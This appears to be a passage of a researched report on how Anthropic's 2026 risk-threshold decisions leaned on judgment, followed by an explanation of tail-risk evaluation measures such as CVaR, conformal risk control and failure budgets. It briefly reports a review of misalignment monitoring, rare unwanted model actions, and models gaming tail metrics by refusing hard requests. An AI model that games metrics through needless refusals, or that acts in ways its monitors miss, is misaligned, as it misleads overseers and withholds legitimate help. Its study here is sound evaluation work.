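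The new policy also dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected to the change, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei's defense is partly convincing, because a fixed threshold is hard to apply when tests can't show whether a model has crossed it. But outsiders lost a commitment they could have held the company to, just as interpreting the evidence was coming to depend more on judgment.

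### A survey of 16 staff

The February 2026 risk report had to address whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated by then, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reasoned that a model that couldn't do this was not close to automating AI research, which served as an early indicator for other fields.

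METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that five of the survey's 16 respondents at first chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

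The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 2% and at 45% would both have chosen it. A developer that considers a missed danger much worse than a false alarm would want to act at chances well below 50%, so even unanimous answers in the lowest category couldn't show that the chance was low enough not to act.

The survey may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger, any corrections were likely to make the model look safer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

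METR also doubted that people can judge such questions well. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them by 19%. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%.

Another objection, to the reasoning rather than the survey, was that progress could speed up enormously even if models did not fully automate research. Models could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while people still chose the direction of research.

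METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It based its view partly on its own tests and partly on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any important field. Much of that evidence came after the model's release, so it supports Anthropic's conclusion better than it supports the original decision.

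### Strong scores and human judgment

Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored far higher than Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. Anthropic decided not to release it generally because its capabilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. High scores were part of the evidence for that increase, but the choice of partners suggests that the model's hacking ability mattered more to the decision than its average score.

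Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was below its threshold for automated research, even though its index of AI progress, which combines many benchmarks, had begun to rise faster, which suggested greater risk. In the system card, its published report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that the size of the acceleration varied with the data and method. It attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers who had no meaningful help from the models available at the time. The main reason for the decision was that staff had used Mythos Preview extensively and found that it didn't seem close to replacing them.

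*RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the card, lists further reasons. Some early claims that the model had produced large research gains did not hold up when investigated. A roughly fourfold rise in staff productivity also doesn't mean progress is four times as fast. Outside testers found that the model rediscovered four of the five key ideas in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but was poor at judging which ideas were good. The testers had little time, so their results may understate what the model could do.

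By June 2026, METR (2026) had run Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability. The tasks did not provide one, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR added that a more confident judgment would require more time, tests and information.

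In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the model was well below the level of its human engineers and that METR's testing was consistent with this. The testing was indeed consistent, but it supported Anthropic's assessment less strongly than that wording may suggest, because it had not ruled out much greater ability.

Scores can be more helpful when a model is no better than one the company has already assessed. Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and was not close to replacing researchers. A comparison like this can save a lot of testing, as long as it covers each dangerous skill separately, because a model with no higher overall score could still be better at one of them.

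### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applied the safeguards for that threshold. It judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. Most of the evidence came from specialists who worked with the model and found that it lacked strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and reliable technical advice. These are plausible bottlenecks, so weakness in any of them is more informative than an average score.

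An outside review of the public evidence also found that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but criticized Anthropic's testing. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If the model could substantially help with a quarter of the projects such experts might try, there would be a 42% chance that three experts with randomly chosen projects would all miss this. With 20 experts, the chance would be 0.3%.

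The reviewers also thought that one automated test, which involved designing RNA sequences, might have underestimated the model. People could work for two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The tokens would have cost about $50, compared with $300 to $500 for two hours of a scientist's time. The reviewers estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and they asked Anthropic to show how the score changed with more computing power. They were most concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks before release.

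A correct threshold decision also does little good if the safeguards aren't running. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that its bioweapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. In the same report, Anthropic downgraded its February verdict.

### An outside check on the misalignment case

In October 2026, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the August report. Their best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe was low, as the report had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, a reason that will weaken as models improve, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well.

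The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. If the company would rate the risk as low whether or not it was, the rating is no more informative than a score on a saturated test. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

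Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Rare events influenced Anthropic's risk rating for Mythos 5.1 more than averages did. The company raised its estimate of the model's alignment risk from very low to low because of incidents it had disclosed. One group of unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, so it would barely affect an average score.

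### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

Even if no single model can replace its researchers, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

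In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

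METR also published a broader investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes its main finding: progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. With that much uncertainty, estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same.

An average over benchmarks was more prominent in this decision than in any earlier one. The main public evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Including unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9, so the choice of models alone closed much of the gap to the threshold.

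The estimate also depends on the index's scale. Suppose the best model scores 100 at the start, 110 after one year and 129 after two. The second year's gain is 1.9 times the first year's. If the index used the squares of these scores, the ratio would be 2.16, and with their logarithms it would be 1.67. The models and their order are the same in all three cases. It is sensible to choose a scale on which earlier progress was linear, but that doesn't make 2 a natural boundary.

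Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence. The argument also shows how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress:

1. Models improve through more computing power for training and through better algorithms. If both normally contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, since (3 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 2. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough.
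2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labor.
3. With the same computing power for experiments, a threefold speedup in algorithms therefore takes nine times as much labor.

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimated that labor would have to increase by a factor of 4 to 9. The required factor would rise to perhaps 10 by late 2026, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times, which is consistent with that estimate, though METR's trial with programmers is a reason to distrust such reports. The same arithmetic supports Anthropic's earlier point about Mythos Preview, since a fourfold increase in labor would double the pace of work on algorithms but speed up overall progress only 1.5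 times if algorithms and computing power contribute equally.

Anthropic announced its decision in the prospectus for its planned share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the text changed. In October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

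A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go.

Anthropic had a good reason to rely on expectations. As it noted in the prospectus, much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. A benchmark index rises only after the research behind a better model is finished, so waiting for a clear doubling would mean acting late.

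But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable safety concern as well as a commercial one, but the redactions leave the public with little besides the benchmark index. As Zinner notes, the prospectus doesn't identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration.

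The policy's plans for this threshold include recording all critical AI development activity and using AI to look for suspicious behavior by people and models. Anthropic also plans more ambitious security research and closer testing of its models for misalignment. In the November 10 filing, it wrote that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied and would publish further reports.

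## Measures built for thresholds and tails

Decisions about dangerous capabilities depended heavily on judgment because test scores weren't enough to settle them. Many ordinary decisions about reliability are easier to base on numbers, as long as the numbers measure the outcome that matters. Several measures, some from finance and reliability engineering, can be used instead of the mean or alongside it.

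### Quantiles and CVaR

Suppose an AI agent handles 20 customer requests. The loss on each request, a number that is higher for worse results, is how many minutes staff spend repairing the agent's mistakes. From best to worst, the losses are:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 14, 60

The mean is 5 minutes. The 90% quantile is the smallest loss that at least 90% of the losses don't exceed. Here it is the 18th loss, 8 minutes. Quantiles suit thresholds, such as a promise that nine requests in ten will need no more than 10 minutes of repair. But they don't reflect how large the losses beyond the chosen point are. If the longest repair had taken 600 minutes instead of 60, the 90% quantile would still be 8.

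Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level a is the mean loss over the worst fraction a of cases. At a level of 10%, it covers the two worst requests, so it is (14 + 60)/2 = 37 minutes. With the 600-minute repair, it would be 307. When the fraction isn't a whole number of cases, the last case counts in part. The worst 12.5% is two and a half requests, with a CVaR of (60 + 14 + 4)/2.5 = 31.2 minutes. (Some writers label CVaR by the share of cases left out, so their 95% is the worst 5%.)

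*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) states that if losses are never negative, CVaR at level a lies between the mean and the mean divided by a. The agent's mean loss is 5 minutes, so its CVaR at the 10% level is between 5 and 50 minutes. A low enough mean therefore limits the tail too.

CVaR gives no information beyond the mean if each case has a single result that is either right or wrong. Every model with a 3% error rate is wrong on 60% of its worst 5% of cases, because all its errors fall within that 5%. CVaR becomes informative when losses vary in size, or when an evaluator knows the failure rate on each task. For example, systems A and B both average 90%, but on their worst tenth of tasks A fails 10% of the time and B fails every time.

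### Protecting groups that nobody named

CVaR is also the highest mean loss that any limited reweighting of the cases can produce. With m cases, *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) writes it as:

CVaR = maximum of Σ pᵢ × lossᵢ, where the weights pᵢ add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/(am)

Each of the 20 requests starts with a weight of 5%. At a level of 10%, each weight can rise at most tenfold, to 50%. The mean is highest when half the weight is on the 60-minute loss and half is on the 14-minute loss, which gives 37 minutes again.

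The mean loss for any group that makes up at least a tenth of the requests can't exceed 37 minutes, because looking only at that group raises its members' weights at most tenfold. This holds whether the group shares an age, a language or a trait nobody recorded. The limit covers only the tested requests, and applying it to future ones requires a margin for sampling error.

The bound is often too cautious, because the worst "group" may be two unrelated requests that happened to go wrong. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) reduce this problem by having the evaluator choose attributes, such as age or region. They train a second model to estimate the expected loss for each combination of attributes, then calculate CVaR from those estimates. This averages out much of the chance variation in losses, but it doesn't cover a group that the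 chosen attributes don't distinguish.

They applied the method to predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. On the worst 5% of patients, the loss was as much as six times the average. A ratio like that could be mostly chance if it were computed from raw errors. Even if the errors followed the same bell curve for every patient, the worst 5% of squared errors would average 5.6 times the mean.

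Another test compared four models that identify land use in satellite images. All were about 60% accurate on images from 2002 to 2013. A model called DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT did best on the worst small groups. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT was 56% accurate and the others 51% to 53%. In Africa, where all four did worst, it was 38% accurate and the others 31% to 33%. Choosing by the tail measure gave the more accurate model here, though this is one comparison of four models.

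Mean and tail scores can also rank models similarly. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) scored 11 models for social harm on 901 sensitive prompts, with three language models as judges. Ranking the models by mean harm gives the same order as ranking them by CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts, except that the second and third models swap places. In the main results, models with similar means differ by less than a tenth in the tail. *SHARP* nonetheless concludes that averages hide large differences in the tail.

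### A guarantee from calibration data

Conformal risk control chooses a setting that controls how cautious a program is, so that the expected loss stays below a target. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the method with a model that looks for polyps in images of the gut. The model gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp, and the program marks every pixel whose probability is above a cut-off. The cut-off is the setting, and the loss is the share of the polyp's pixels left unmarked.

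The method has three steps:

1. Collect n calibration images on which the polyps are already known.
2. Calculate the mean loss R on these images at each cut-off.
3. Choose the highest cut-off at which (nR + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the target.

The added 1 stands for one more image with the worst possible loss. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, R must be at most 9.91%. Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of their data, and the loss on the images not used for calibration averaged 9.87%.

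The guarantee is called distribution-free because it holds for any distribution of losses, however good or bad the model is. But it requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as when they are all drawn at random from one source.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expected loss is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. A hospital has only one calibration set, which may lead to a higher loss than this average. In the polyp experiment, the loss had a standard deviation of 1.14 points between splits. If the losses followed a bell curve, they exceeded 10% in about 45% of splits, though some of the variation between splits came from the choice of test images.

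Strict targets also require a lot of data. Even if every calibration loss is zero, a 10% target requires at least 9 cases, a 1% target requires 99, and a one-in-a-million target requires almost a million.

The target is still a mean, and a mean loss of 10% could come from missing every tenth polyp completely. To handle thresholds, Angelopoulos and colleagues count a loss as 1 if it exceeds a set limit and as 0 otherwise. Suppose a hospital wants at most a 5% chance of missing more than a fifth of a polyp. With 1,000 calibration images, it needs a cut-off at which the model misses more than a fifth of the polyp in at most 49 of them.

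*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that uses sorted losses to put an upper bound on a quantile. In the simplest case, the bound is the largest loss. The chance that n independent losses all fall below the true 95% quantile is at most 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 59. The largest of 59 losses is therefore an upper bound on the 95% quantile, with 95% confidence. With 20 losses, the largest is an upper bound on the 86% quantile at the same confidence. The firm with the customer-service agent can therefore be 95% confident only that at least 86% of similar requests will need an hour or less of repair.

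*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control to CVaR. *Prompt Risk Control* chooses prompts for language models using bounds on the mean, CVaR and inequality of losses. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) argues that earlier quantile methods often overestimate risk, which makes a program more cautious than necessary.

### When real use differs from the calibration data

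Suppose a hospital buys a new camera that supplies 10% of its images, and the model misses every polyp in them. If the loss on the other images stays at 10%, the overall loss rises to 19%. The calibration was correct for the hospital's earlier images, but it doesn't fit the new mix.

When only the mix of cases has changed, an evaluator can reweight the calibration data. If elderly patients make up 10% of the calibration set but 30% of real patients, each of their images should count three times as much, and the other images somewhat less. Reweighting requires knowing the new mix, and it can't help with the new camera, because the calibration set has no images from it.

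The guarantee can also fail when a more cautious setting sometimes raises the loss. A stricter chatbot filter blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, so a loss that counts both kinds of error can rise or fall. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) notes that the original method can then fail arbitrarily badly. The paper offers guarantees that depend on how much adding or removing one calibration case changes the risk.

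*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that with m possible settings and n calibration cases, the loss exceeds its target by at most an amount of order √(log m / n). Without the constant factor, the bound for 100 settings is about 7 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 0.7 points with 100,000.

### One failure in 10,000 uses

Rare failures can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose 5% of an agent's uses end in a mistake that costs $2, and one use in 10,000 ends in a disaster that costs $10,000. On average, ordinary mistakes cost $0.10 per use and disasters cost $1.00, so disasters cause 91% of the expected harm.

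A test of 1,000 uses has a 90% chance of including no disaster, in which case it will put the harm at about $0.10 per use. With one disaster, the estimate jumps to about $10.10. A test of 10,000 uses is still unstable:

| Disasters in the test | Chance | Estimated harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | $0.10 |
| One | 37% | $1.10 |
| Two | 18% | $2.10 |
| Three or more | 8% | $3.10 or more |

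Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true mean would take about 830,000 uses.

CVaR describes this harm better but is no easier to estimate. The true mean loss over the worst 1% of uses is $102, but the estimate from a test without a disaster would be $2. Estimating the frequency and cost of disasters separately works better. If 10,000 uses include no disasters, the zero-failure bound on their frequency is still three in 10,000, or $3 of harm per use. Accident records or insurance claims may provide a better estimate of the cost than the test can.

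### Failure budgets and hard limits

A failure budget sets how much failure a service may have, with serious failures counting for more. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, gives a critical failure 3 points, a high-severity one 2, a medium one 1 and a low one 0.5. The budget for every 1,000 requests is 1 point for critical decisions such as medical triage, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. The share of the budget used is:

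(total points / thousands of requests) / budget

In one example, a credit service has one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests. That is 5 points, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests, so the service has used 5% of its budget. (Bajaj's own table gives 50%, which doesn't match the formula.)

These weights are too close together for failures that differ greatly in harm. Bajaj's heaviest weight is only six times the lightest, while a disaster in the earlier example does 5,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. A medical service with 100,000 requests could have 33 critical failures and stay within budget. A budget also counts only the failures that someone notices. Bajaj classified 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning that monitoring did not detect them.

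In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. The evidence must include exposure, such as the number of tasks or hours, because a list of incidents alone doesn't give a failure rate. Evaluators also have to retest the affected parts of a system when its model, prompt or tools change.

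With any system of points, enough small improvements can make up for a serious failure. A hard limit prevents this. The buyer first excludes every model that breaks the limit, then picks the one with the best mean of the rest. Abhishek and colleagues suggest setting such a limit on CVaR. A limit of 3.6 on their scale would admit Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 3.50, and exclude Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 3.78, even though Claude's mean harm is slightly lower. Abhishek and colleagues recommend sorting models into broad tiers of risk, since models this close may be impossible to separate statistically.

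A hard limit should apply to the upper bound on a failure rate, not to the number of failures observed, because a rule that allows no failures in testing is easiest to pass when the test is very short.

### Separating tasks, runs and models

Chance makes the worst tasks look worse than they are, just as it does with the worst groups. If system A attempts each task five times, its worst tenth of tasks will appear to have a success rate of about 62% instead of their true 90%. A hierarchical model corrects for this by estimating how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks and how much from chance between runs.

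For M tasks with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the mean score as:

(τ² + v/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and v is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single run. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, τ² is 1/12 and v is 1/6, which gives these standard errors:

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
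|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.2 points |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 6.8 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 6.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |

In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu estimated a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which made the score look almost three times as precise as it was.

Keller and colleagues add differences between models in their February 2026 report for NIST. They use generalized linear mixed models, which in a simple form are:

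log(p / (1 − p)) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

The difficulties follow a bell curve, and pooled data from all the models help to estimate them. Keller and colleagues applied this approach to 22 language models on three benchmarks. For performance on the wider population of similar questions, it gave similar scores to ordinary averaging but narrower intervals. It can also expose problems with a test. According to NIST, the estimated difficulties on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

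The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, which evaluators can only partly check. For instance, a bell curve may describe most questions well but assign a nonzero chance of success to a few questions that the model can never answer.

### What these measures cost

Tail measures use less of the data than a mean does. At a level of 5%, only one case in 20 counts toward CVaR, so an evaluator needs 20 times as many cases to base the result on as many as a mean would use. Of the 901 prompts in Abhishek and colleagues' study, about 45 fall in the tail. The error bounds that Li and colleagues prove also grow in proportion to 1/a, where a is the level.

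Rankings by CVaR can depend on the chosen level. If every answer from a rival to the customer-service agent took 6 minutes to repair, the rival would have a worse mean, 6 minutes instead of 5, but a better CVaR at every level below about 83%. Rankings can also depend on the number of attempts. Milletarì and Kundu found that extra training raised a Qwen model's success rate on single runs but made no statistically clear difference to its chance of succeeding at least once in 5 or 20 attempts. Buyers should therefore fix the level and the number of attempts before they see the results, so that a seller can't choose whichever ones look best.

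Each measure can also be gamed once it becomes a target. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when training rewards the average, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Training on CVaR removes much of the incentive to make this trade, but a model can also lower its CVaR by refusing difficult requests. A developer judged by the 90% quantile can ignore the worst tenth of cases, and a team with a failure budget can meet it by classing critical failures as minor. Reporting the mean and the refusal rate alongside a tail measure makes it easier to notice when a model has improved its score by refusing. Someone outside the team should rate the severity of failures counted against a budget.

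The table matches common kinds of outcome to suitable measures.

| What matters | Measure | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of many similar jobs | Mean, weighted by the value of each job | Many different tasks in the same mix as real use |
| Whether a job meets every requirement | Share of jobs fully completed | Finished work judged by the client's standard |
| Whether a task succeeds every time | pass^k | At least k runs of each of many tasks |
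| Results of acting at one cut-off | Both error rates there, or net benefit | Labelled local cases, the base rate and the costs of errors |
| Service to every named group | Worst-group accuracy with an interval | Hundreds of cases from each group |
| Service to groups nobody has named | CVaR of expected losses | Graded losses, recorded attributes and a large sample |
| Keeping most losses under a limit | Upper bound on a loss quantile | At least 59 independent cases for the 95% quantile |
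| Keeping a mean loss under a target | Conformal risk control | Calibration cases like those in real use, and a loss that caution never raises |
| Total harm from failures of very different sizes | Frequency and severity, estimated separately | A count of uses, good detection of failures and outside evidence of costs |
| Avoiding even one disaster | Hard limit on the upper bound of the failure rate | About three trials without failure for every one divided by the permitted rate, or a tested rare-event method |
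| Whether a model could help an attacker | Best performance on the hardest step | Strong elicitation and trials with people |
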